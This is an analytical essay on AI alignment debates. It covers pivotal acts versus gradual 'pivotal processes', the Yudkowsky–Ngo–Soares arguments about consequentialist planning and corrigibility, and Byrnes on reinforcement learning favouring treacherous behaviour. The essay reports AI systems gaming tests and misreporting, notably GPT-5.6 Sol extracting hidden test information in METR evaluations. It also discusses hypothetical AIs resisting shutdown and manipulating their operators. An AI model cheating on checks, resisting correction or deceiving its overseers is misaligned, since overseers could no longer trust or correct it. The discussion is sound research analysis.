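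Securing computers and detecting rogue AI need very different capabilities. An AI that wrote verified software for one device at a time might be quite narrow, and each success would help raise the danger threshold even if the rest of the internet stayed insecure. Such software would not end the acute risk period on its own, because hacking is only one route to catastrophe. A worldwide detector might come closer, but it would have to withstand the most capable AI anyone managed to run.

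Proving a theorem could be narrow work for an AI, and a machine-checked proof would be easy to verify, but nobody has named a theorem whose proof would prevent other developers from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky imagined aliens who promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory that he took to be only mildly beyond human reach. He thought a fairly shallow theorem prover might plausibly earn the reward, and said that if any proof alone would save the world, he would immediately switch his efforts to finding it.

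### Many contributions instead of one act

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that there is no weak pivotal act, but he objects to looking for a single act at all. If several states and companies each built part of the immune system, they would achieve the same result as a pivotal act without one institution or AI system doing it alone. He calls this a *pivotal process*.

Critch argues that planning a unilateral act does harm even if nobody attempts it. Other laboratories would fear that a company planning to burn the world's GPUs might destroy everything by mistake, and would race to carry out their own plans first. The company would also need employees who were willing to break property laws and ignore national borders. Its chief executive would worry that one of them might leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company. Critch thinks a distributed process would be safer because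 it can change the world piece by piece, and easier because it would cause less alarm. He does not claim that humanity will manage the necessary coordination.

Christiano, who also expects many ordinary contributions to add up, is not especially confident in governments. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he agrees with Yudkowsky that the world might respond in a totally unproductive way even if everybody recognised the danger. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests speaking of an "AI defense system" instead of a pivotal act. The term leaves open what form the defence takes, but its author still expects such a system to require aligned AI capable enough to run it.

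A small calculation shows when gradual contributions could work. Let hₜ be the chance that somebody causes a catastrophe in year t, assuming nobody has done so before. The chance of getting through n years is

$$S_n=\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-h_t)$$

A successful pivotal act reduces h, the yearly probability of catastrophe, to almost zero in one step. Gradual work can eventually have the same effect if it reduces h fast enough. Suppose, for illustration, that h starts at 10 per cent. If it never falls, the chance of getting through twenty years without a catastrophe is about 12 per cent. If it halves every year, the chance of never having one is about 81 per cent, even though no single year's improvement is decisive.

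If h starts at 60 per cent, the same yearly halving leaves only about a 20 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Pessimists expect a result near this or worse, because more actors will be able to build the dangerous system each year. If their number doubles while each one becomes half as likely to cause a catastrophe, the total risk hardly changes. Ngo complained that the pivotal act framing "builds in doom by default", and the calculation partly supports him. If catastrophe is nearly certain within two years, only a sudden and drastic change can prevent it. But someone who assumes a lower starting risk also needs evidence for it, and gradual contributions do not provide that evidence.

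Pessimists make other objections to pivotal processes. Yudkowsky asked who would control Critch's emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had talked about burning GPUs partly to be frank about how frightening any sufficient action would be, and he thought Critch's version sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. A reply in *Pivotal acts means something specific* adds that people relying on general rules, such as that complex problems rarely have sudden solutions, would have no warning if AGI were an exception.

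The defender of pivotal acts who proposed brain emulation also distinguished two meanings of "safer". A delay can make a project less likely to cause a disaster itself but make a disaster more likely overall, because somebody else acts first. As an example, he said the US Food and Drug Administration restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from bad tests but did much more harm by leaving people without any. Another participant replied that looking for decisive acts makes people overlook small changes that could together shift the whole situation, such as a programme with an 80 per cent chance of making a further 20 per cent of developers take safety seriously each year.

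Some tasks in a pivotal process may need much less capable systems than any single pivotal act would, but Critch and Christiano have not shown that a passively safe AI would be enough for such a process.

### Work that people cannot afford at scale

The need condition is that people cannot already do the task. Yudkowsky relied on it when he asked why nobody was already monitoring all AGI projects. But people may lack the labor for a task rather than the insight, as with the secure computers described in the debate over Critch's proposal. If engineers can build one for a satellite or another safety-critical job, they have the necessary insight, but doing the same for the world's power stations, hospitals and data centres would take far more labor.

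The condition should therefore be that people cannot complete the task *at the required scale and before the deadline* without AI. This makes more tasks eligible, such as inspecting software, searching for signs of undeclared data centres and repeating safety experiments.

Yudkowsky gave part of a reply while discussing another point with Ngo. He said that asking someone in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine would have been about as hard a request as asking for a hundred million, because the difficulty was in having the facilities to make any at all. The comparison is a fair test of each proposed task. Alignment research may be like making the first vaccine, in which case a million mediocre researchers might never produce the missing idea. Securing ordinary software looks more like making additional doses once the facilities exist. The objection that so many AI workers would be collectively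 dangerous still applies, but a pessimist who makes it would have to show that people could not limit what the workers do or how they communicate.

### What a slowdown would change

Much of the difficulty comes from the deadline, which people can influence. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, brought the speed of AI development into public debate. An agreed slowdown would make more tasks sufficient to end the period of acute risk, because developers would no longer have to finish them within months, but it would not reduce the capability that any particular task requires.

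Human enhancement would be impossible in a two-year emergency but might be feasible over several decades. Gradual improvements in computer security would have time to accumulate. If the useful range of capability lies below the danger threshold, developers could also keep their systems within it for years and get much more work out of them. And if the leading companies and states wanted the agreement to succeed, the task would change from defeating them to checking that they kept their promises and finding the people who had made none. Less capable AI might be able to help with that.

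*AGI Ruin* contains the pessimist's main reply. If all the powerful actors stop in unison, they only delay the deadline unless progress in computer hardware and software also stops completely all over the world. Otherwise, actors with less and less computing power become able to build the dangerous system. Suppose it currently costs C to build, the cost halves every τ years, and the agreement binds everyone who can spend more than B. The first unbound actor can afford the system after roughly

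$$t=\tau\log_2\frac{C}{B}$$

For example, if the system costs $32 billion, the cost halves every year and the agreement covers everyone able to spend more than $1 billion, the delay lasts five years. If the parties also slow the underlying progress so that the cost halves only every two years, the delay lasts ten. Stopping all progress would make the delay indefinite, which is why Yudkowsky treats anything less as temporary. The formula holds only if nobody bound by the agreement cheats, although each party would have a strong incentive to do so if its rivals had stopped.

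A temporary delay is still enough if somebody completes a task that ends the period of acute risk before the delay runs out. In its 2024 update, MIRI saw a "glimmer of hope" that governments might prevent the development of unaligned superhuman AI, or that humanity might take on a large project to end that period. Soares and Yudkowsky would prefer to use the extra time to make people smarter, while Christiano and Ngo would expect AI to do much of the necessary research.

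For the second plan to be safe, the slowdown would have to begin before the leading systems passed the danger threshold. After that, an agreement that only stopped developers from making their systems stronger would leave the dangerous ones running. Developers would have to restrain those systems, shut them down or return to weaker ones, and a weaker system might not be able to do the research they wanted the extra time for.

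## The argument that the work itself demands dangerous cognition

How weak an AI can be and still end the period of acute risk depends on the kind of thinking the task requires. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the danger comes from the work itself, so developers cannot get rid of it by choosing a different design for the system that does the work. Ngo and Yudkowsky went through most of the argument in September 2021, and Soares, who moderated, then wrote up the parts that he thought had not come across. Nobody numbered the premises at the time, but the argument has five steps:

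1. The task needs a plan or design that people could not find themselves.
2. A plan that works must bring about a narrow outcome in many different circumstances, without its parts working against each other.
3. Finding such a plan takes a strong and general search.
4. The kind of search that training finds first does not stay within the area developers intended.
5. So the weakest system able to do the task is dangerous unless its aims are right.

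### A plan that people could not find

Soares begins by arguing that if a short series of obvious actions would end the danger, people could start today, so he expects the solution to take a long series of clever actions. But people may lack the labor rather than the cleverness, as with securing the world's computers.

Ngo also suggested that people might fill the gaps in an AI that is brilliant at some things and hopeless at others. Together they could find a plan that neither could find alone, so the AI would need less generality than the plan seems to require. He drew an analogy with evolution. Some things that are trivial for an engineer, such as a spinning wheel, are very hard for evolution to produce, and animals that had evolved with a little human help might have turned out very different from the ones that exist.

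Yudkowsky tends to answer such suggestions by asking for a specific example. When Ngo wrote up his own views, Yudkowsky commented by asking which restricted set of questions would be enough to save the world without needing machinery that generalises dangerously. Ngo had already said he should think more about which specific pivotal acts he would defend.

### Plans like laser light

Soares asks readers to imagine a plan for founding and running a Silicon Valley startup that makes its user rich almost every time, whatever competitors do. The plan must therefore include ways to notice and respond to competition, perhaps even superhumanly good methods for finding and exploiting rivals' psychological weaknesses. Such a plan keeps adjusting to reach a target, and Soares finds it frightening whether or not the system that wrote it had goals.

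For contrast, he considers what GPT-3 would have produced if someone had forced it to write a detailed plan for saving the world. He expects that the plan would have ignored circumstances, called for impossible actions and included steps that undid one another. To illustrate the last fault, he describes a plan that trades 5 oranges for 2 apples and then trades the 2 apples for 4 oranges. Each round loses one orange in five. Someone who starts with 100 oranges and trades all of them every round has, after ten rounds,

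$$100\times\left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^{10}\approx 10.7$$

oranges. No single value for an apple justifies both trades. If an apple is worth *v* oranges, the first trade makes sense only if 2*v* is at least 5, so *v* must be at least 2.5. The second makes sense only if 2*v* is at most 4, so *v* must be at most 2. A trader who keeps to one value never makes both trades at a loss.

Mathematicians have proved many results of this kind, known as coherence theorems. Roughly, an agent that never throws away resources in such cycles acts as if it had consistent preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares extend the idea to everything a long plan uses, and argue that a plan works only to the extent that its steps do not cancel each other out. Yudkowsky compares this to a laser. Unlike the light from an ordinary lamp, the waves in a laser beam travel in the same direction and in step, although no mechanism inside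 the laser enforces the order at every point. He sees the same coherence in a long piece of arithmetic, where dozens of separate thoughts end in a statement that is still true and still about numbers, although nobody checked any of those thoughts against every number.

The trading example also shows that the theorems don't determine which values to hold. Any fixed value for an apple avoids the loss, whether one orange or ten. Soares can therefore be fairly confident that a plan able to force history into a narrow band is "lasing", but he can't infer the direction from the theorems.

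Yudkowsky then used the comparison to explain why control is difficult. A beam that has to hit a distant target must refocus in fog and get around mirrors. Shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam, and changing its goals is like putting up mirrors. The people doing this want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except their own interference. Yudkowsky thought this was a good analogy for why *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct it or turn it off, conflicts with what makes a planner powerful. He added that a roomful of people at a workshop had spent several days trying to describe a system that lets people shut it down without steering them into doing so, and that every proposal had failed.

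The fruit example supports consistency much better than it supports resistance to shutdown. A trader with one price for apples can stop when the market closes and lose nothing, unless she has a goal that extends past closing time. The workshop's failures are some evidence that planners tend to have such goals, or at least that nobody knows how to specify a planner without them. Yudkowsky expects people to reply that they will build an agent that does not calculate expected utility. He thinks this misses the point, because whatever makes any agent effective will have a similar structure.

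Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about a similar case when they resumed on 14 September. Ngo described an agent whose sense of honor makes it refuse money. Yudkowsky answered that unless honor helped the agent reach some outcome, optimisation for other outcomes would not have produced it. Ngo pointed out that evolution produced an instinct not to kill, and people don't experience it as a means to anything. Yudkowsky replied that people don't see their own consequentialism clearly, and he doubted that the instinct was universal. He may be right about the instinct's origin, but developers would like an AI to have just this kind of restraint, one it doesn't treat as a means to an end.

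### Searching for the plan

Ngo questioned whether making good plans requires search. The visual cortex recognises objects without searching for high-scoring results, and he asked why a planning system could not choose its plans in the same way. He also gave the example of a poet who thinks only a few words ahead but still produces a long, highly polished poem. Yudkowsky agreed that the visual cortex does little searching, but replied that no animal is only a visual cortex. He compared a planner that is not consequentialist about its plans to water that isn't wet, because a plan is by nature a path through time to some outcome. His point establishes that the output is about outcomes, but leaves open how much searching the system had to do to produce it.

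Soares argued more concretely, in the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan in advance. Suppose a research programme consists of twenty experiments, each with three possible results. A plan that covers every sequence of results needs 3²⁰ branches, or about 3.5 billion, and on many of them the planner would have to work out new scientific concepts for results that will never occur. A researcher who thinks as she goes only has to deal with the twenty results she gets.

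He concluded that someone who asks an oracle for such a plan will get one of four things:

- a report that it found no plan;
- a report that it ran out of time or memory;
- a plan that includes running some other reasoning system as events unfold;
- a request for constant new information, in return for one step at a time that people cannot easily understand.

The two reports are useless. If the plan relies on another reasoning system, developers have to align that system, and if the oracle directs every step itself, they have to align the oracle. Soares conceded that enormous amounts of fast trial and error might cure cancer without any of this, but he knew of no pivotal act that looked as easy.

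Commenters tested his claim on chess. One thought a good coach could write instructions that would beat him at least once, and that an AI might find unnoticed regularities in an expert's play. Another was sure that Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, would easily beat a beginner who had read a chess book written by God, because Carlsen would still calculate further ahead and remember more openings. A third replied that if God could predict Carlsen perfectly, half a page would be enough, since the beginner would only need a list of moves. The exchange suggests that a short fixed plan works against a weak or predictable opponent, but otherwise someone has to keep thinking during the game.

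A person could revise the plan. Soares anticipated this and argued that a loop in which people and an AI revise the plan together still steers history towards a target, as long as it works. He is right about the loop as a whole, but the people do part of the searching. If they do a large part, the AI may need to do much less search than the finished plan suggests.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky doesn't expect strong, general search to stay confined to the tasks developers choose, which makes it more worrying. He compares it to training a system to drive only red cars. The system will also be able to drive blue cars, because color makes no difference to driving. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, and the patterns it finds for red cars are very close to those for blue cars. The developer might train the system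 to *refuse* to drive blue cars, but won't get one that drives red cars superbly and is *unable* to drive blue ones. Driving red cars stands for scientific or engineering work, and driving blue cars stands for taking over the world.

Yudkowsky argued that a hard problem contains many subproblems, and that an easy way to solve them all is to use patterns that fit together and apply to every one. He expects many kinds of search to find such patterns before they find a separate solution for each subproblem. He told Ngo on 14 September that the human brain is large but its coherence is simple, and that a simple pattern can carry over between situations that are only weakly alike.

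Yudkowsky also had some evidence from AI. In 2008 he had argued against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training for each of many domains. GPT-3 later generalised more widely, and from a simpler design, than even Yudkowsky had argued. He also recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words), could handle about 4,000. Ngo did not find a tenfold extension surprising and said a hundredfold one would surprise him a little. Both models' abilities extended beyond their training, but only from some text to other text, which is a much smaller step than from doing science to seizing power.

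Ngo also questioned how anyone could know which abilities belong together. Yudkowsky had told him that people who don't understand the machinery behind theorem proving will imagine it as more separate from other abilities than it is. Ngo replied that people who don't understand the mechanisms also tend to lump different abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes, ears or the brain areas behind them would assume that anything that can see can also hear. People who don't understand the mechanisms can therefore be wrong in either direction. The metaphor doesn't settle the question either, because its two tasks differ only in paint. Designing a vaccine and deceiving a government might differ that little, or they might differ as much as driving a car and flying a helicopter.

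Yudkowsky thinks the task matters. He said an AI trained to prove theorems, with its search kept somewhat separate from its pattern recognition, would plausibly be relatively slow to become able to take over the world, and would reach that point at a higher level of skill. He expected more trouble from profitable tasks and from every task he could think of that would save the world.

His claim is also about what happens by default. When Ngo summarised him as saying that an AI able to do these tasks "will need to" search in a very general way, he objected that few properties are necessary in every possible design. He agreed that people could in principle build an AI that could drive red cars but was totally incapable of driving blue ones, but he expected that the first car-driving AI gradient descent found would drive both. Two days later, in a comment on Ngo's summary of the conversation,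 he replaced the claim that "it'll be very hard to" constrain the search with "I don't currently see how to".

Yudkowsky makes the same qualification in *AGI Ruin*, where he writes that he does not consider any of the difficulties he lists impossible for human science, given a hundred years. His example of a missing simple solution is the ReLU, a function in neural networks that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. For decades researchers mostly used sigmoids, which are more complicated and work much worse in networks with many layers. He fears that developers will have only the equivalent of sigmoids when they first need a safe AI to work.

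### Flint handaxes and the argument from evolution

Ngo summarised Yudkowsky as seeing a deep connection between solving intellectual problems and taking over the world. Yudkowsky replied that the same connection exists by default for chipping flint handaxes, if a creature learns to chip them in a very general way, and that intellectual problems are not special in this respect.

Human intelligence is Yudkowsky's main example of an ability spreading far beyond the conditions that produced it. Human ancestors were under pressure to survive and reproduce on the savannah, where understanding nuclear physics would not have helped them. In his sketch, early gains in intelligence may have come from something like choosing mates who made neat handaxes. Outwitting other humans then became very valuable, which required modeling other minds. People could use the same ability to model their own minds,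 and this made their intelligence more general. Natural selection favored reproductive success throughout, and it eventually produced a species that built nuclear power stations.

Ngo proposed estimating whether the same would happen to an AI engineer by comparing how much extra reward it gets during training from beginning to model humans with how much it gets from improving at engineering. If improving at engineering brings much more reward, training should mostly produce an engineer. Yudkowsky answered that humans did not get nuclear power by being rewarded for it either. Ngo thought this depended on a constraint that AI does not share. The genome can carry only a little of what parents have learned, so each human has to learn most things afresh, and evolution had to favor flexible learners. A neural network keeps what it has learned in its parameters, and its developers do not make it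 start again every generation.

He later developed a second objection in Ngo's own account. Human brains closely resemble chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated too recently for evolution to have made major changes to their algorithms. He therefore prefers to explain human success without such changes. On his account, chimpanzees have a fair amount of general intelligence, but it is not directed at learning useful skills, and they lack a culture that accumulates knowledge. Humans acquired both advantages and pulled far ahead. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so they have no similar leap left to make. If he is right, the gap between humans and chimpanzees is poor evidence for a core of general intelligence that applies easily to everything.

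Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, found part of this unconvincing. She thought that even if surviving among chimpanzees and doing science are very different, predicting the world and influencing it might have much more in common. A pessimist who doubts that one core ability explains everything humans do could therefore still accept the premise, since an AI scientist would mostly need to be good at prediction.

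Yudkowsky himself warned that what animals cannot do is not a reliable guide to what an AI cannot do. He imagined an AI that builds tiny machines the way a beaver builds dams, with specialised learning and no understanding of anything else. No animal has smelted iron, although iron claws would surely be useful, which might suggest that specialised minds have narrow limits. But he noted that computers can do things, including in chess, that slow, noisy neurons cannot.

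### A planner for hypothetical problems

A system's abilities alone don't show that it is dangerous, because a system that can drive a blue car might never do so. Ngo tried to separate ability from use by describing a system that plans for imaginary situations. He granted that it must reason about consequences, but said that a system is really a consequentialist only if it chooses what to say in order to bring consequences about.

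Yudkowsky conceded that the idea is coherent and that such a planner would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. But it would need only a description of the actual world to start planning for reality, so he concluded that the danger lies in the structure of planning, not in whether the system cares about the real world. Even if its inputs were kept imaginary, its plans might be dangerous, because wording that would kill or mentally corrupt readers in the imaginary world might do the same to real readers.

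Feeding the planner the real situation removes the difference between the two planning problems, but it does not give the planner a reason to deceive the person who asked for the plan. Ngo turned next to the possibility of such deception.

He divided a plan into a part that helps the person carrying it out and a part that works against that person. He thought one part might be much larger than the other, though he did not think they differed in kind or could be cleanly separated. He asked whether training could lead an AI to spend 99 per cent of its time on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would execute the plan. The categories would be no more fundamental than moving and thinking are for humans, but they might still correspond to a real division inside the system.

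Yudkowsky replied that an AI which designs nanomachines and spends 1 per cent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. For the AI to be safe, the fraction has to be so small that it never finishes the thought. A rough calculation supports this, because if the design takes the equivalent of 10,000 years of human work, the AI spends the equivalent of a century thinking about how to kill its operators. He also doubted that the AI would separate the two kinds of thinking. A machine that outputs whatever leads to the most paperclips does not distinguish between an output that improves a factory and one that deceives an engineer.

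Whether the system lets the 1 per cent affect its output matters more than the percentage itself, which both men treated as a measure of danger. A security engineer spends far more than 1 per cent of her time thinking about how to rob her employer, and this makes the employer safer. To trust an AI in the same way, developers would have to know that training had never rewarded a successful manipulation, which would be hard to establish if they chose plans by how much they liked them. Ngo later wrote that, for Yudkowsky, "no training regime" produces the 99 to 1 split. Yudkowsky again narrowed the claim, saying he meant the methods that developers find first, in the three months to two years before somebody else destroys the world.

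Ngo also hoped that training could supply the right aims directly. If developers rewarded obedience across a large amount of data, he expected it to become about as strong as the human survival instinct. People sometimes override that instinct, but he thought obedience of that strength would be a good start. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to maximise the number of one's descendants, which hardly anyone has. Ngo pointed out that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made it their goal, whereas an AI could understand obedience. Yudkowsky answered that optimising hard for one thing tends to make a system care about other things that accompanied it during training, so a system that understood obedience perfectly could still care about high ratings instead.

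### Where Ngo leaves the argument

Ngo accepts much of the argument for sufficiently advanced systems. He began the first conversation by agreeing that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs would be very difficult. A year later, *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) argued that AGIs will likely pursue goals that are very undesirable for humans unless people take substantial action to prevent it.

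Ngo disagrees with Yudkowsky about the first systems above human level. Humans are far from perfect consequentialists, and the culture they grow up in changes how single-mindedly they pursue goals. Ngo thinks early AGIs could be superhuman researchers and still fall at least as far short of perfect consequentialism as humans do, in directions that developers choose during training. Yudkowsky expects this gap to start shrinking at the level of the most capable humans. He also thinks a sufficient task needs skill well above theirs, so the AIs Ngo finds reassuring would be too weak to do it.

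Ngo had also argued earlier, in a passage that *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles* quotes, that power is useful for almost any goal, but that this makes an agent dangerous only if its goals are large enough to benefit from a lot of power and it will pursue that power to extremes. He thought it unclear whether AGIs would have goals like that. For example, an AI that wants only to finish today's design has much less to gain from controlling a country.

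On 14 September Ngo made a more general complaint, that Yudkowsky trusts a single powerful abstraction too much. Yudkowsky's earlier writing had emphasised recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to become more capable. Deep learning then produced powerful systems by using far more computing power, without self-improvement. Yudkowsky replied that his argument had been right about self-improvement, but that something else had happened first. Ngo answered that the argument had therefore needed the unstated premise that nothing else would make its subject less relevant. Yudkowsky accepted this, and Ngo thinks the argument about consequentialism needs the same premise.

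This is a good reason for the pessimist to be less confident, but a weaker reason for optimism, because the next surprise might bring danger sooner. Yudkowsky thought it reasonable to expect another revolution in AI before AGI, but not to count on it helping. He put the chance of being saved by such a lucky surprise at less than 10 per cent, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of it.

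Soares traced the disagreement to how far systems can get with what he and Yudkowsky call shallow patterns, the memorised regularities that they thought explained GPT-3. He expected a sudden change once AI could make deep, laser-like plans, and doubted that anything before that point would save the world or destroy it, although he admitted that GPT-3 had surprised him. He also suggested that optimists might have a more modest hope, that even if systems from before that change cannot end the acute risk period, they might be around long enough for people to study them and learn how to align the frightening ones that follow.

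### What the premises rest on

Yudkowsky and Soares support some of their premises with arguments that a reader can check. They argue that if an easy plan existed, people could already be following it. The main weakness in this argument is that people might lack only the labor to carry out such a plan. Coherence theorems support the claim that a good plan does not work against itself. The claim that strong search is needed rests partly on how fast the number of contingencies grows, and partly on a judgement that shallow patterns can achieve little, which Soares presents as a prediction.

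The claim that search will not stay in its intended area has the weakest publicly available support. It relies heavily on the analogy with human evolution, and also on the surprising breadth of GPT-3 and an intuition that Yudkowsky says he has not managed to convey. The conclusion about danger depends on this weakly supported claim and on the assumption that training will not reliably produce the intended aims.

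He described the intuition as an ability to see consequentialism in many places where others do not. Some children see 1 + 2 = 2 + 1 and understand at once that order never matters in addition, while others have to see it again with apples and then with money. He thinks most people need similar exercises to recognise consequentialism, but he does not know which ones to give them. He had already thought about human intelligence and evolution, but he understood it himself only with a third example, a story he was writing about a time-travel paradox. He also recalled the physicist Richard Feynman's account of students in Brazil who had learned that light reflected from "a medium with an index" is polarised, but did not realise that this applied to sunlight on water.

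Yudkowsky compared people who keep proposing safe planners to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who respond to each refutation with a more complicated design. The comparison would be fair if his generalisation about search were as secure as the laws of thermodynamics, but nobody has tested it nearly as thoroughly. Physicists can dismiss a new machine without finding its flaw because those laws have survived an enormous number of experiments.

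He has a second reason for leaving the argument incomplete. In his comments on Ngo's write-up, he said he had a more detailed picture of what GPT-like systems lacked but would not publish a convincing and correct list because it could help people build AGI. Ngo asked how they could make progress without publishing dangerous information. One way is to test real AI systems, since the results do not depend on either man's private view of intelligence.

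## Whether long, hard tasks bring outcome-seeking with them

By 2023 language models could write essays and working code, but few seemed to want anything. Optimists asked when the people who had expected dangerous agents would change their minds. Soares replied that the models also couldn't yet carry out large and novel engineering projects, and that this inability and their apparent lack of wants were more or less the same fact. He reasoned that long plans keep getting disrupted, so a system that still reaches a distant result must be good at noticing each disruption, getting around it and returning to the same target. That amounts to wanting in his behaviorist sense, so he thought an AI with the ability but without the wanting was close to a contradiction.

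He called the claim vague and almost tautological. It is close to a tautology for tasks that are hard because of surprises, such as running a company, but less obvious for tasks that are hard for other reasons. One of his examples was a long series of books with a lot of foreshadowing, but a writer can decide on the ending first and then add the hints, without overcoming any obstacle. A commenter accepted the claim for planning but doubted it for design work, such as on a rocket. The claim therefore applies more directly to an AI that runs a research programme than to one that produces a single document.

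Soares added a second claim, for which he said he had even less argument. An AI that has learned to pursue targets need not pursue the one its developers trained it on, just as evolution did not produce people who aim to leave descendants. He expects an AI to end up with a mix of aims that correlated with the intended one during training, and to treat anyone who tries to shut it down as another obstacle. Most of the danger depends on this second claim, because an AI that overcame obstacles only for its users, and stopped when they told it to, would be very useful and fairly safe.

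Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who is pessimistic about alignment, later reviewed Soares's post and thought its main point was correct but not new. In his view, investors are paying companies to fix the same lack of persistence that reassures people worried about AI. He didn't think this proved that disaster was coming, and he listed three ways it might be avoided. An AI might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override its other aims. Its motivations might work in a way that never makes turning against people look attractive. Or developers might keep people in the loop and not build such systems.

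### Which obstacles a system treats as its business

Some defenders of the second way out think training determines what an AI regards as its job. One of them, in a 2026 exchange about an essay by Amodei, compared two programming agents. One asks which actions would make it most likely that the software gets written, and notices that taking over the world is among them. The other has been trained to do the kinds of things that produce good code. It may understand the argument for taking over the world and still not act on it, just as a person can find an argument valid and be unmoved. On this view, an AI can be extremely persistent about fixing a failing test without caring who controls the computer.

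People work in both ways. Reaching the Moon requires reasoning back from the desired result to the actions, but experts in established fields mostly see the right move at once, and novices are often the ones who try to derive it from the goal. The defender thought that today's language models work mainly like the experts, though he wouldn't have wanted to risk building an AGI based on that argument. He was answering a critic of the essay, who had argued that an AI that doesn't tend to seek power in some form won't be powerful enough for the task people want done, and that even if it were, somebody else could easily build a stronger one that does. The first part of this argument is the pessimist's claim about the usefulness threshold, which the critic asserted without the support it needs. The second part is about reckless developers.

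In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes draws the distinction more precisely. Consequentialist preferences are about the state of the world after an action is over, usually long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. Wanting to be a good friend is an example of the second kind, and a person can put all her intelligence into it without looking for loopholes. Byrnes expects a superintelligence to have some consequentialist preferences, because the best way to accomplish ambitious things is to want them accomplished. But he thinks it could have other preferences too, a combination he calls "impure consequentialism".

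Byrnes considers three reasons to expect only pure consequentialists. The first is that they might outcompete the others. He answers that an AI equal to a million very fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, who was not a pure consequentialist, could stop anyone from ever building a rival. If that is right, an AI could end the acute risk period without being the single-minded optimiser that Yudkowsky describes, although it would be far past the danger threshold. The second is that an AI might lose its other preferences as it reflected on them, which Byrnes thinks is probably wrong. The third, which he takes seriously, is that training might select for pure consequentialism because it earns the most reward. A reward that depends on what developers can observe does not distinguish between not doing bad things and not getting caught, and he expects a strong learner to settle on not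 getting caught.

### Reinforcement learning and the forecast of 2021

In 2021 Soares and Yudkowsky expected that shallow systems like GPT-3 would neither save nor destroy the world before a sudden change to deeper planning. No AI has done either, so the forecast, read literally, still stands. Developers have since changed how they train language models. They still begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but they now add a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

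How much this matters depends on where a model's abilities come from, and Byrnes offers some partly invented numbers for a difficult proof. An untrained network would produce it with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1 per cent, training on human ratings to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers to 30 per cent. Each stage's contribution in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the improvement:

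$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-50}}\approx 156,\qquad \log_2\frac{0.01}{0.001}\approx 3.3,\qquad \log_2\frac{0.30}{0.01}\approx 4.9$$

Pretraining supplies about 95 per cent of the total. Byrnes concludes that a language model does skilful things mostly because a person would do them in similar circumstances, and that it picks up ordinary human decency along with the skill. He therefore thinks most alignment researchers are right not to suspect the language models of 2025 of secret plotting.

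But the last five bits, though few, turn a model that almost always fails into one that often succeeds, and they select for success by whatever means worked. Byrnes imagines sorting a model's behavior after pretraining into a large share that is nice and stays nice, a small treacherous share that is nice only until an opportunity comes, and a remainder that is grumpy or incoherent. Training on human ratings removes most of the remainder, but raters can't tell the two kinds of niceness apart, so the ratio between them stays the same. He expects reinforcement learning for competence to enlarge the treacherous share at the expense of everything else. Part of his evidence is that heavy users found the newer reasoning models more inclined to lie and cheat. He allows that developers can reduce this effect by fixing faulty training tasks, but doesn't know whether they can eliminate it.

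Optimists and pessimists can both fit these models into their views. Optimists can say that shallow patterns went much further than Soares and Yudkowsky expected, and that AI has become useful gradually, while pessimists can say that reinforcement learning is now supplying the deeper planning that was missing in 2021, along with cheating. By 2023, Soares had already softened the picture of a sudden change, describing the gap between existing AI and long-horizon agents as a matter of degree and steadily closing. That makes the theory easier to believe but harder to test, since no particular model's good behavior would count heavily against it.

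### Cheating on a test of long tasks

When an agent breaks a rule, investigators still need to find out why, because the remedy depends on the cause. The agent may have an aim of its own that the rule obstructed. It may recognise the rule but break it to get the result it was asked for, which is over-pursuit of the task. Or its training may never have given it that limit. The predictions also differ. An agent with its own aim should keep pursuing that aim when the task changes, over-pursuit should end when the task is done, and a clear instruction should largely fix a missing limit.

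METR (2026), an organisation in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's test uses over a hundred software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same standard set-up. In one task Sol extracted information about hidden tests, and in another it obtained hidden code that detailed the expected answer.

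The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts. If METR counts them as failures, as it usually does, Sol's estimated time horizon is about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). If it counts them as successes, the estimate is more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts the test. If it discards them, several of the most informative long tasks have no data left, and the estimate is 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

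Soares's claim offers an explanation for this problem. A hidden test is an obstacle between the model and a passing score, and tests of long tasks are meant to measure the ability to get around obstacles. Getting around this one counts as cheating only because the rules forbid it, and a model that ignores the rules looks about twenty-four times as capable. But cheating did not rise with ability as consistently as his claim might suggest. With cheating scored as failure, Transformer puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that is also publicly available. If METR ran both in the same set-up, it caught Opus 4.6 cheating less often than Sol. Something besides ability on long tasks, most likely training, affects how often a model cheats.

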